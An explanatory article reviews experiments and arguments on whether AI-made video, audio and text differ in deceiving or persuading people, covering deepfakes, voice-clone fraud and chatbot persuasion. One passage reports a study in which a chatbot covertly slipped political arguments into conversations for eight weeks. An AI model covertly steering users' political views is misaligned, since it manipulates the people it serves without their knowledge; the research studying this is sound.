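# Does AI-generated video and audio persuade or deceive more than text?

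## What is being compared, and what "more dangerous" can mean

A false story can reach people as text, a still picture, a sound recording or a video. The form a message takes is its modality. Pictures, sound and video are richer media than text because they carry more sensory detail. Faking them well used to take money and skill. The first recorded deepfake dates from 2017, according to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had a first-year undergraduate make deepfakes with easily available online tools.

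During the 2024 US election campaign, at least 39 states had passed or were considering rules on AI-made political advertisements, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Much of the alarm about such material rests on the assumption that a fake video or a cloned voice is more dangerous than the same falsehood in text. "More dangerous" can mean several things, and researchers who seem to disagree have often measured different ones.

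### The media and the fakes

Text covers headlines, articles, posts and chat messages. A typical fake is a made-up headline about a senator's scandal. Audio is sound without pictures. Before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, about 20,000 residents got an automated phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Video is moving pictures, usually with sound, such as a campaign advertisement.

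A deepfake is video or audio in which someone has used AI to show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic one that Andrew Cuomo's team released to smear his opponent Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race. Not all deepfakes are meant to deceive. In a sample of 70 from the 2024 presidential election, Wack and colleagues classed 78.3% as unrealistic (such as candidates shown as superheroes or film villains) and only 11.6% as both realistic and hostile. Sources also differ on whether to group AI-written text with deepfakes. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* excludes such text, even when it is false, while Chinese legislation, as AlgoSoc notes, covers text, images, audio and video under the single term "AI-generated synthetic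 content".

Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheapfake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for manipulation that needs no AI, only cheap software or none at all. The stock example, in Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake*, is a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk.

Out-of-context video is real, unaltered footage with a false label, such as video of last year's flood posted as this morning's dam failure. Paris and Donovan count it as a kind of cheap fake, but it is useful to treat it separately because a forensic tool that looks for tampering will find none.

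*Visual disinformation in a digital age* (2023) distinguishes the richness of a fake's medium from the sophistication of its manipulation. A deepfake and a headline differ in both. If the deepfake does more damage, the cause may be the moving pictures and have little to do with the AI.

### Five questions in one

How dangerous a fake is depends on whether it reaches people, whether they believe it is genuine, whether it changes their minds or actions, whether that change lasts, and how bad the result is.

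In an invented example, a forger wants to ruin a mayor, Anna Holt, by claiming she promised donors she would sell the city hospital. The forger can write a headline, clone her voice for a recording, or make a video of her at a dinner table. Each version goes into the feeds of 100,000 people. The numbers below are also invented.

| | Headline | Recording | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take it in | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
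| Share of them who think it genuine | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Share of them who stop supporting Holt | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Supporters lost that day | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
| Still lost a month later | 300 | 200 | 450 |

People are most likely to believe the video, and it reduces Holt's support more per viewer than the headline does per reader. But the headline loses her more supporters on the day, because twice as many people take it in. A month later, the video accounts for more lost supporters, because half of its effect remains, compared with a quarter of the headline's. The recording is the least effective in the feed, but whoever cloned Holt's voice can also call her campaign treasurer and ask for an urgent transfer. That one call could do more harm than the loss of 900 supporters.

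Many more viewers think the video genuine (55%, second row) than abandon Holt (3%, third row), because some never supported her and others don't mind selling the hospital. A person may also doubt that she said it and still think less of her, because the story fits what they already suspected. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats belief and persuasion as separate outcomes, and in its data video's lead over text was larger for belief than for persuasion.

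Real studies show the same unevenness. The undergraduate working for Murphy and colleagues faked scandals about two Irish politicians. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of those who read the false story later "remembered" the event, against 14% of those who got the audio or video deepfake. Richer media look more dangerous by that measure, but the deepfakes lowered willingness to vote for only one of the two politicians and were not consistently more effective than plain text.

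Reach is the easiest of the five to forget, because in most experiments the researchers make sure that participants receive the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot without guaranteeing this. Unlike a static message (a fixed text, recording or video), a chatbot answers what people say. For eight weeks, this one slipped in arguments for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when they fit naturally into the conversation. Even after the researchers added features to bring the subject up, 40% of the people assigned to this chatbot never encountered the argument. The average shift in opinion was about a tenth of what a single openly persuasive conversation produced. Part of that gap is due to limited reach, but passing remarks must also be less persuasive than a sustained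 argument.

### How a modality experiment works

If a researcher compared people who had already watched the Holt video with people who had read the headline, any difference between the groups might come from the people rather than the version. People who click on clips may be younger, or already angrier with the mayor. Random assignment avoids this problem because it uses a computer to choose by chance who gets which version. Large groups then start out alike on average, so a later gap between them is due to the version.

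The two experiments that Wittenberg and colleagues ran in spring 2021 are a good model. They used 7,609 Americans and 72 genuine clips. The first experiment used political advertisements, and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each person was assigned three or four messages and, for each one, randomly chosen to watch the clip, read a transcript, or get nothing. The transcripts included notes on what the camera showed, so that readers and viewers had the same information. The researchers then asked questions on five-point scales. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, they asked whether he had actually said that public college tuition should be free and, separately, whether it should be.

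Without a control group that gets nothing, a researcher who finds no difference between video and text cannot tell whether both worked or neither did. Some studies also give control groups something else to see or do, which allows other comparisons. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger built a mock news feed that presented an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a headline or an openly comic impersonation. Another group saw a real attack advertisement instead, so the scandal could be compared with ordinary political attacks, and another saw no attack at all. Velez and colleagues gave their controls a chat about autumn at the end, so that they also spent time talking to a machine.

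Only six of the 22 deepfake studies in the review by Ching and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2024, compared deepfakes with text or text with a photograph. The other 16 may show that a deepfake has some effect, but they cannot show that text would have had less.

Researchers often measure opinion both before and after the message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated the same political issue from 0 to 100 at both points, with a static message or a chatbot conversation in between. Random assignment makes the first measurement optional, but taking it shows how far each person moved and makes the estimate more precise. Researchers need another measurement, days or weeks later, to learn whether an effect lasts, and none of the 22 studies had one. However, PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment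 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults that spread its three parts over a week.

The wording of the task matters as much as the timing. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) took 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, and showed each at random in one of seven forms, from a transcript to video with sound and subtitles. In the first experiment, they told people that half the speeches were fake and asked which ones. This measures detection accuracy, the share of items people sort correctly when asked to. It doesn't measure what people believe while scrolling with no reason for suspicion, and a medium that makes fakes easier to catch when people are looking for them may not do so when they aren't.

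The number of test messages also matters. The results of a study with one deepfake may mostly reflect that deepfake's particular script and slightly unnatural mouth. Groh and colleagues suspect that small sets of test messages are one reason findings in this field conflict. They cite an experiment with three fake news videos that found a stronger effect for video than for text, and another with six political deepfakes and nine real clips that found no difference.

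### Points and standard deviations

Studies mainly report results in percentage points or in percent. If Holt's support falls from 50% to 45%, that is a drop of 5 percentage points, or 10 percent, since 5 is a tenth of 50. News reports sometimes confuse the two.

Percentage points suit yes-or-no outcomes. For ratings, researchers mostly use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread. Say four people rate Holt on a five-point scale and answer 2, 2, 4 and 4. The average is 3, everyone is one point away from it, and the SD is 1. If they answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is still 3 but the SD is 2. Now let a video lower every rating by 0.2 points on average. In the first case that is 0.2 SD, in the second only 0.1 SD, because the same movement is smaller beside the disagreement that was already there. To compare video with text:

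effect in SD = (average after video − average after text) ÷ SD of the answers

In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated a baseline video 6.18 for credibility on average, and a version with synthetic pictures and narration 5.64. The standard deviations were 0.99 and 1.17, or about 1.08 combined, so the drop of 0.54 points is about half a standard deviation.

If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves a person from the exact middle past about 4 in every 100 others, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves them past about 19. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 SD. That was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points when they treated one of the questions as a vote for or against. The eight weeks of hints shifted opinion by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point in the vote, though the vote estimate is too uncertain to distinguish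 from no change. The units don't convert at a fixed rate, because the number of votes that change depends on how many people are close to the line between for and against.

### Which text?

The hardest choice in these comparisons is what to put in the text condition, because writing "the same message" is less simple than it sounds.

The strictest comparison is between a video and its transcript. The transcript keeps the words constant, and Wittenberg and colleagues added notes on the visuals to keep most of the other information constant too. Any remaining difference should come from seeing and hearing the video. But people who write to persuade don't normally use annotated transcripts. A columnist with the same facts would put the damaging one first and cut the rest, and for that reason Wittenberg and colleagues think their design probably overstates video's advantage over text.

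A transcript is also never quite equivalent to the video. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, students who labelled clips for political content and slant agreed with one another more when they watched the clips than when they read transcripts. Readers also have to imagine what viewers see. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which introduces a collection of films for research on moral judgement, links the more abstract thinking that text encourages to milder judgements of wrongdoing. So someone who reads the Holt story may be judging a somewhat different version of the dinner from someone who watches it.

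A news report of the remark adds a third party who vouches for it, so the reader judges whether the newspaper would print it if it were false, rather than whether the voice is really Holt's. A bare headline also removes almost everything the reader could check, such as a stiff jaw or an odd turn of phrase. Barari and colleagues found a headline about as credible as the deepfake, whereas people in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues believed video more than a transcript. The different comparators may explain the disagreement, but these two results can't confirm that, because the clips were fake in one study and genuine in the other. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fake videos, both cheapfakes and deepfakes, did substantial damage to an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not.

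Some experiments test what video adds to text by showing both together. In Murphy, Ching and colleagues' *Face/Off* (2023), all participants read two-sentence descriptions of film remakes, some of which never existed, and for half of the films they also saw a clip. On average, 49% claimed to remember a fake remake, and the deepfake clip did not raise that figure. This design is closer to social media, where a clip usually comes with a caption.

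The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of sight and sound needs to compare the video with its transcript. Someone deciding which AI capability to restrict first needs to compare it with the best text the forger could have written, because a forger without the video tool will use that text instead.

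## Three answers and the reasons behind them

Some writers on AI disinformation think fake video and audio are more dangerous than text. Others think text is at least as dangerous, mainly because AI can produce so much of it. Still others doubt that any general ranking holds, because a false claim about a cancer cure and a fake call from someone's boss work in different ways.

### The case that fake recordings are worse

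The best-known warning comes from two American legal scholars. Chesney and Citron, in *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, argue that recordings persuade like nothing else because people who see or hear one become witnesses themselves. They no longer have to decide whether to trust another person's account. Together with related work in psychology and philosophy, the argument runs:

1. People trust what looks and sounds like the real world more readily than a written description of it.
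2. They have had good reason to, because a convincing recording used to be very hard to make unless the event had happened.
3. AI now lets almost anyone make a convincing recording of something that never happened.
4. Recordings also take less effort to follow than text and stir stronger feelings.
5. So the same lie does more damage as a recording than as text.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as trusting whatever an expert says. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, proposes that the technology of a medium can trigger such shortcuts whatever the message. Moving pictures with sound trigger the realism heuristic, by which people trust content because it resembles the real world. With text, a writer has to describe what they saw and a reader has to picture it, and both steps leave room for mistakes and lies. People seldom notice that they are using the shortcut, so they can often say only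 that a clip seemed credible. Von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025), in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, say the same idea applies to deepfakes and cloned voices.

Recordings have also earned trust over time. The philosopher Rini (2020) points out in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that people rely heavily on one another's word, and that recordings help to keep speakers honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until investigators got a tape from his office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, the chance of being recorded is enough to give a politician a reason to tell the truth. A forged recording exploits this trust, and a forged letter has less of it to exploit.

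Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019) describes two hoaxes that a fake recording might have made more convincing. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, tried to convince Americans that there had been a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story spread far, because there was no evidence for it and people could easily check the facts. Chesney and Citron imagine the Ebola story accompanied by a fake recording of a phone call in which the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes the outbreak and asks for a cover-up.

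They also worry that a fake recording released just before an election, or just as a sports league starts picking new players, could do its damage before anyone exposes it. But a forger can time a written rumour just as well, so this warning applies more to recordings than to text only if recordings are more believable. The same goes for their point about speed. In a study they cite, people were 70% more likely to retweet false news than accurate news, but that finding doesn't compare video with text.

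Watching a video takes much less deliberate effort than reading. Viewers also attend to the voices, movement and scenery, which leaves them less attention for checking the claim. A recording can also provoke a stronger reaction. Chesney and Citron think a fake video of a police shooting might bring people into the streets when a written account would not. In India, innocent people died after doctored videos circulated on the messaging app WhatsApp. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) ask in *Seeing Is Believing* whether the same rumours would have provoked such a response if they had spread as text or audio. We can't tell from the deaths alone, because nobody knows what the mobs would have done after reading the rumours.

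In 2020, Rini found deepfakes not yet fully convincing and based the argument on how the technology was expected to improve. The World Economic Forum (2026) thinks those improvements have now arrived. It says that the tell-tale glitches have gone and that anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake.

Deepfakes deceive people only as long as people trust recordings. But Chesney and Citron also warn of a "liar's dividend" that grows as that trust falls. The more the public hears about deepfakes, the easier it is for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Don Fallis, that the spread of deepfakes makes video in general weaker evidence. Both the deception and the denial can do harm, but if people stopped believing video altogether, fake video would lose its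 advantage over text.

### The case that text is at least as bad

Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) argue in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that the obsession with deepfakes misses a bigger threat, AI-generated text. They open with the story of Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, who in March 2026 shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. They rely on a report that pooled 24 trials. It comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body for which they both work.

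Part of their case is that text costs very little to produce in any quantity, and AI can rewrite it for each audience. The forger who wants to ruin Anna Holt, the invented mayor, might make one good video for the whole city. With a language model, the same forger can warn nurses about their jobs, tell pensioners how far away the next hospital is, and ask local business owners which of their competitors paid her. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warned in an article from about 2022 that fake text "may prove even more vexing" than visual deepfakes, because language models could imitate how a particular community writes and no tool could reliably detect the results.

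Quantity can also persuade people by itself. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory told the Columbia Journalism Review that the most common AI-run accounts on X just echo other people's posts. These accounts can create a "majority illusion", in which an opinion looks more common than it is. This would persuade people through what Sundar describes as the bandwagon heuristic, the assumption that a story is probably good if other people think it is.

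Text also has room for argument. A thirty-second clip holds about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and many people can read 100 or more in that time. Readers can also stop, go back and follow a chain of reasons. The effort of reading may help a forger. Ching and colleagues describe earlier research in which photographs were no better than simple written stories at planting false memories, perhaps because the readers had to think harder about what they were taking in.

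Valenzuela and Herasimenka think that visible errors in fake pictures, such as a hand with seven fingers, have taught people to be sceptical of what they see online. A false sentence has no such visible errors, so readers can only check what it claims and where it came from. The World Economic Forum, however, thinks that fakes no longer contain these errors. Both could be partly right if people distrust video out of habit even when they can no longer find anything wrong with it.

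Text can also deceive people through search engines and chatbots. When a chatbot gives someone a false answer about a rash, the answer comes as help they asked for, from a tool they use every day. Sundar suggests that people also apply a machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine has no ideological bias. In an experiment from before chatbots were common, people rated identical news stories higher when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that chatbots seem to be more persuasive than fixed text, so most existing studies may understate the danger. However, much of this danger comes from the chatbot's own mistakes, or from whoever controls it. Holt's enemy can run a chatbot but can't easily control what popular chatbots tell people about her.

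As premises and a conclusion, the case for text is:

1. The total harm from a falsehood depends on how many people it reaches and how well it suits them, as well as on the force of each copy.
2. AI makes text cheaper to produce and easier to tailor than video.
3. False text has no visible flaws, has room for argument, and turns up in tools that people trust.
4. So AI-written text does at least as much harm as fake recordings, even if one video does more than one article.

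Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Chesney and Citron that a fake video is worse than a fake article. Chesney and Citron mostly compare one fake with another, whereas Valenzuela and Herasimenka compare everything a forger could put out. Premise 2 seems the most likely to weaken, because video is getting cheap too. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also call text the most "persuasive" risk, but the findings that they and the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describe are about how accurate and credible people thought the misinformation was, not whether it changed their minds.

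### The case against a single ranking

In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 specialists to rate the threat from AI-generated text, images, audio and video on a scale from 1 to 7. Overall, the specialists rated video highest, at 6.19 on average, and text lowest, at 5.57. But the highest-rated format varied by subject, with video first in politics (6.31), text in health (5.80, against 5.13 for video) and audio in finance (5.65).

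These numbers are weak evidence. Only about 12% of the people invited took part, nearly all of them from Europe or North America, and the margins of error overlap so much that the order within health and finance could be due to chance. The numbers are also based on opinions about danger rather than measurements of harm.

Loth and colleagues' explanation is more useful than the ratings. With false medical advice, the claim does the harm, and it works well in writing. In a payment fraud, the attacker has to get past an identity check, so the cloned voice matters a great deal, while the message may only be a request to pay an invoice. With a political video, people argue about whether the footage is authentic.

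The premises are that different harms require a fake to do different things, and that no medium is best at all of them. Text is good at making a case, while a familiar face or voice is better for impersonating someone. The most dangerous medium therefore depends on the harm, and an average over all harms would be a poor guide for a bank or a health ministry. Some of Chesney and Citron's own examples fit this argument well, such as a fake sex video, which humiliates the person in it without making a case for anything.

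The audience matters as well as the harm. Sorell doubts that better technical quality is what makes people believe a visual fake, and an episode described in *Deep Fakes* supports this. In 2018, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fake, even though it was poorly made and the real picture was already circulating widely. Those most ready to believe it were presumably people who already disliked the campaign for gun control.

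For reasons like these, von Sikorski and Hameleers reject both talk of an "information apocalypse" and the idea that AI disinformation hardly matters. They think it is too early to judge and want researchers to pay more attention to context. They also point out that people can use AI fakes in private messages to hurt someone they know, which a study of election campaigns would miss.

The claim that everything depends on context is hard to refute unless someone says in advance what it depends on. Loth and colleagues do this, and they present their scheme as a hypothesis for testing. Under their scheme, for example, the harm in health comes from the claim being made, and the medium matters little. That would be hard to maintain if videos of unknown speakers misled patients far more than the same advice in writing.

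### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement is about seven factual questions. People who reject a single ranking expect the answers to vary with the type of harm, so they infer little about fraud from a result about political scandals.

| | Richer media are more dangerous if | Text is at least as dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | people accept a fake recording more often than the same story in writing | people believe both about equally, or have learned to distrust video |
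| Persuasion | a recording changes attitudes or behaviour more per person | a well-argued text changes them as much |
| Quality of fakes | more realistic fakes deceive more people | belief depends mostly on the story and the audience |
| Survival after exposure | a recording keeps its influence on people who know it is fake | exposure cancels that influence, or false text survives exposure equally well |
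| Interactivity | a recording does more than a written conversation, or a cloned voice makes conversation more persuasive | an AI system that answers objections in writing does more than a recording |
| Reach | people watch and share clips more than they read and share text | cheap, tailored text reaches more people in total |
| Type of harm | the worst harms require a recognisable face or voice | the worst harms require arguments or a large number of messages |

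## Are fake video and audio believed more than fake text?

Loth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 54 experts for *The Mitigation Paradox*, and 78% rated video deepfakes about elections as the most urgent risk from AI disinformation. Experiments on whether people believe fake recordings more than fake text have had much more mixed results, and a large American experiment found practically no difference between video, audio and text.

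### The invented Warren scandals

Barari and colleagues ran that experiment in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. They hired a professional impersonator of Elizabeth Warren, filmed her performance in a kitchen and made the deepfakes with industry partners. The scripts imitated "hot mic" scandals, in which a politician says something damaging without knowing that a microphone is on. In an early version of the paper, quoted by Harvard's Nieman Lab, the researchers say they wanted remarks Warren might plausibly have made. Absurd scripts would have failed to deceive people in any format, which would have made the comparison useless.

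The fake appeared in the mock feed among real stories about the candidates in the 2020 Democratic primary. The researchers counted people as deceived if they thought the item was more likely to be real than not. The video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the headline 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

The early version gave different figures, which are also in circulation: 47% for video, 48% for audio and 43% for text. Whether video or text comes out ahead in that version depends on the measure. Video had the higher percentage, but text had a slightly higher average rating (3.30 against 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5). In both versions, the researchers attributed the differences to chance.

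A finding of no difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. The early version offers some evidence that it could. An openly comic sketch by the same impersonator deceived only 30% of viewers, so people did respond to how the scandal was presented, yet a bare headline deceived nearly as many people as the deepfake. The sample was also large, so if the six groups were about equal in size, the true gap between video and text is probably no more than four or five percentage points in either direction.

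The deepfake did not hurt Warren's standing detectably more than the real attack advertisement did. In the early version, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 than people who saw no attack, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the headline. The researchers treated the 2.9-point gap as no effect. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a gap that large would turn up only about 6 times in 100 if the two formats did equal damage. The experiment is better evidence that people believed the formats equally than that the formats hurt Warren equally.

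Party mattered more than format. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandals, and people with more sexist attitudes were also more likely to believe them. Within each of these groups, whether the scandal came as video, audio or text made little difference. People who knew a lot about politics were no better at spotting the fake in their feed.

In a second task, the same people watched eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Party loyalty distorted their judgement of real footage more than of fakes. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats accepted a real clip of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. More Republicans (81%) than Democrats (58%) also accepted a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19.

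The content of the clip made an even bigger difference. Only 21% of people recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton criticising an opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Trump announcing his resignation. That is a range of 68 points within a single medium, compared with 2 points between the three media in the feed. However, these two clips were the extremes of the set, and people were looking for fakes.

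This result may not hold in other settings, because all the scandals in the feed were about one famous politician, the only written version was a headline, and the deepfakes date from 2020. Nieman Lab noticed that some of the study's imitation CNN and Fox News captions had the wrong typeface or spacing, which may have tipped off regular viewers of those channels.

### A missing airliner and a peace deal

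Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, found different results for two false stories in the same experiment. In December 2023, they showed 982 American adults mock news articles falsely claiming that a missile had struck flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, or that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had reached a peace deal. Each false story came as text, an AI-generated still picture or an out-of-context video. Everyone saw both topics, in random order, and rated credibility on a seven-point scale.

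For MH370, the format made no detectable difference, and people found every false version less credible than authentic news. For Ukraine, they found the video more credible than the text and, by a smaller margin, than the AI picture. The video contained no AI, only real footage with a false label. Because the experiment didn't include a deepfake, it shows that video can make a false story more credible, but not that AI increases this effect.

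Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that the Ukraine story differed in that the war was more prominent in the news, it divided Americans more, and plausible real footage was available.

The footage probably affected how credible people found the stories. Archives hold plenty of film of the two presidents that could pass for a peace announcement, but nobody has produced film of a missile hitting the airliner, so viewers have more reason to doubt a clip of that. People inclined to believe in conspiracies also found the MH370 story more credible in every format, which suggests that their outlook explains much of why they believed it.

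Two stories aren't enough to separate these explanations. Separating them would require testing a divisive topic with no usable footage and an obscure one with plenty. The MH370 result also doesn't prove that the formats were equal. The study had nine groups, or about 109 people in each if the groups were equal in size. Chance alone can produce a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups that small, so a modest advantage for video could have gone unnoticed.

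### Experiments that video won

Sundar, Molina and Cho tested three false stories on 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna. In one, a factory made rice out of plastic; in another, villagers caught a terrorist posing as a clothes seller; and in the third, the politician Arvind Kejriwal asked for votes while drunk. All three had circulated in India as videos, and none needed AI. For the Kejriwal clip, someone had slowed the sound so that he slurred. Interviewers approached people at home and in public places and showed each person one story as a WhatsApp message.

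On a seven-point scale, the videos scored 4.58 for credibility, the audio versions 3.94 and the texts 3.87. The gap between video and text was about 0.4 standard deviations. When interviewers asked directly whether the story was real, 58% of viewers said yes, compared with 48% of listeners and 33% of readers. About a quarter of the viewers explained their answer by citing how real the video looked, including one who said, "I saw the plastic rice being made in front of me."

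That 25-point gap between video and text comes from about 60 people per format, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 points. Even 8 points is larger than the Warren experiment's results allow, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

Video's advantage in India came from people who cared little about the topic. Those who cared a lot found the text and audio versions more credible than the video. This makes sense if the realism heuristic is a shortcut for people who aren't thinking hard, and it could explain why video had no advantage in the Warren experiment, where many participants had strong party loyalties. But it doesn't fit the Ukraine result well, because video had an advantage there on the more prominent and divisive issue. The India finding is also uncertain because interviewers asked how important the issue was after people had seen the story,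 and people who had just come to believe that their rice was plastic would probably call the issue important.

Ching and colleagues review two further experiments in which people rated the deepfake version as more vivid and more credible. Hwang, Ryu and Jeong (2021) compared text alone with text plus a deepfake from an art installation. Lee and Shin (2022) compared text, text with a photograph, and a deepfake made with face-swapping software. In two other experiments, people did not find the deepfake more credible than the text. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2022) compared a political deepfake with text, and Hameleers (2024) compared a deepfake, a cheapfake and text.

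| Experiment | Fake recording | Written version | More credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | Deepfake video; fake audio | Headline | No clear difference |
| Hameleers and van der Meer, MH370 | Out-of-context video | News article | No clear difference |
| Hameleers and van der Meer, Ukraine | Out-of-context video | News article | Video |
| Sundar, Molina and Cho | Misleading or crudely edited video; audio | Text based on the video | Video |
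| Hwang, Ryu and Jeong | Deepfake plus text | Text alone | Deepfake plus text |
| Lee and Shin | Face-swap deepfake | Text, with or without a photograph | Deepfake |
| Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber | Political deepfake | Text | No advantage for the deepfake |
| Hameleers | Deepfake; cheapfake | Text | No advantage for the deepfake |

In these experiments, the use of AI doesn't explain why some fakes were believed more than text and others weren't. Deepfakes were believed more than text in two of the five experiments that tested them, and ordinary footage with a false label or a crude edit was believed more in two of three.

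Differences in the written versions explain more of the disagreement between the studies. Hwang and colleagues gave one group a text and the other group the same text with a deepfake added. Their result shows that a deepfake can make a written claim more credible, but it doesn't show that a deepfake alone is more credible than text alone. Sundar and colleagues picked stories that already had a video and turned the videos into text, so their participants read text that wasn't originally written to be read. Barari and colleagues used a headline, which people see in their feeds every day.

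Video's advantage over text may also depend on what the footage shows. A video of a machine turning plastic into rice looks like proof that it happens. A video of Warren making a remark adds less to a report of the remark, because people can judge either one by whether it sounds like her. This is a guess, and the Indian data don't support it, since video's advantage didn't differ detectably between the rice factory and drunken politician stories. But Sundar and colleagues had only about 20 people for each combination of story and format, so they could have detected only a very large difference.

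Far fewer of these experiments tested audio alone. In the Warren study, audio deceived slightly more people than video did, and the difference was statistically significant in some of the statistical models in the early version. In the Indian study, audio scored about the same as text on the credibility scale. Some listeners believed the Kejriwal recording because they recognised his voice, while others rejected it because the voice sounded wrong to them. Both studies used public stories, so they provide little evidence about phone calls in a relative's cloned voice.

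### Adding the studies up

Ching and colleagues found six format comparisons. Of the four that measured credibility, two favoured deepfakes and two found no advantage. The other two measured false memories and found deepfakes no better than text at creating them. This tally gives small experiments the same weight as large ones. The review also leaves out the Indian study, the published Warren study and the Ukraine comparison because of its cut-off date and its focus on deepfakes. With these included, the tally would still be tied, since one favours video, one finds no difference and one has mixed results.

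Only four of the 20 experimental studies in the review reported checking how convincing their deepfake was. If a deepfake did no better than text in one of the other studies, the reason may be that it was poorly made.

Kang and Valadez (2025) pooled results from 24 experiments with 20,685 people from 10 countries in their meta-analysis, *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*. They found that deepfakes heightened emotions, and that media literacy influenced how exposure affected credibility and willingness to share. But the control conditions varied between the experiments, so the pooled effects aren't a comparison of video with text. Hameleers and van der Meer did make that comparison and found no difference in emotion between the formats.

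The claim that text has become the greater danger rests mainly on *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment that covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council, more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text, while people have grown more sceptical of visual fakes, including deepfakes.

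These are trends across studies. Neither the Council's summary nor the article by Valenzuela and Herasimenka reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to get the same falsehood as text or as video. Without that, the studies being compared differ in many ways besides format. Suppose one study finds that 50% of people believe an article about Anna Holt's hospital deal, while another finds that 20% believe a video of her confessing to murder. The entire gap could arise because the murder claim is harder to believe, whatever the format.

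The trends also don't show which format people believe more, because they only describe changes in credibility. If the credibility of fake video had fallen from 60% to 50% while that of fake text had risen from 30% to 45%, people would still believe video more. Valenzuela and Herasimenka's finding that people often rate false AI-written text as more credible than truthful information doesn't involve video. Some of the 60 effects are about countermeasures such as labels and corrections, so fewer than 60 concern how credible the fakes were to begin with.

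The meta-analysis gives a reason not to rely too much on older experiments. If people have grown warier of visual fakes, video's advantage in India may have shrunk since 2021. But most of the pooled evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, so it can't show whether Indian WhatsApp users have become warier too.

Visual fakes can mislead people even when they seem less credible. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants saw the same politician and the same false message as a deepfake, a cheapfake or an out-of-context video. They rated the deepfake and the cheapfake low on credibility, but both still left them with a false belief.

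## Does video change minds more than text?

Video changes people's minds slightly more than text does, but it has a much larger advantage in convincing them that an event took place. The best evidence comes from two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, one using political advertisements and the other COVID-19 clips. All the clips were authentic, so the results are about video in general rather than deepfakes.

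### Belief and agreement

The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video against transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |
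| Agreement with the message, transcript against no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

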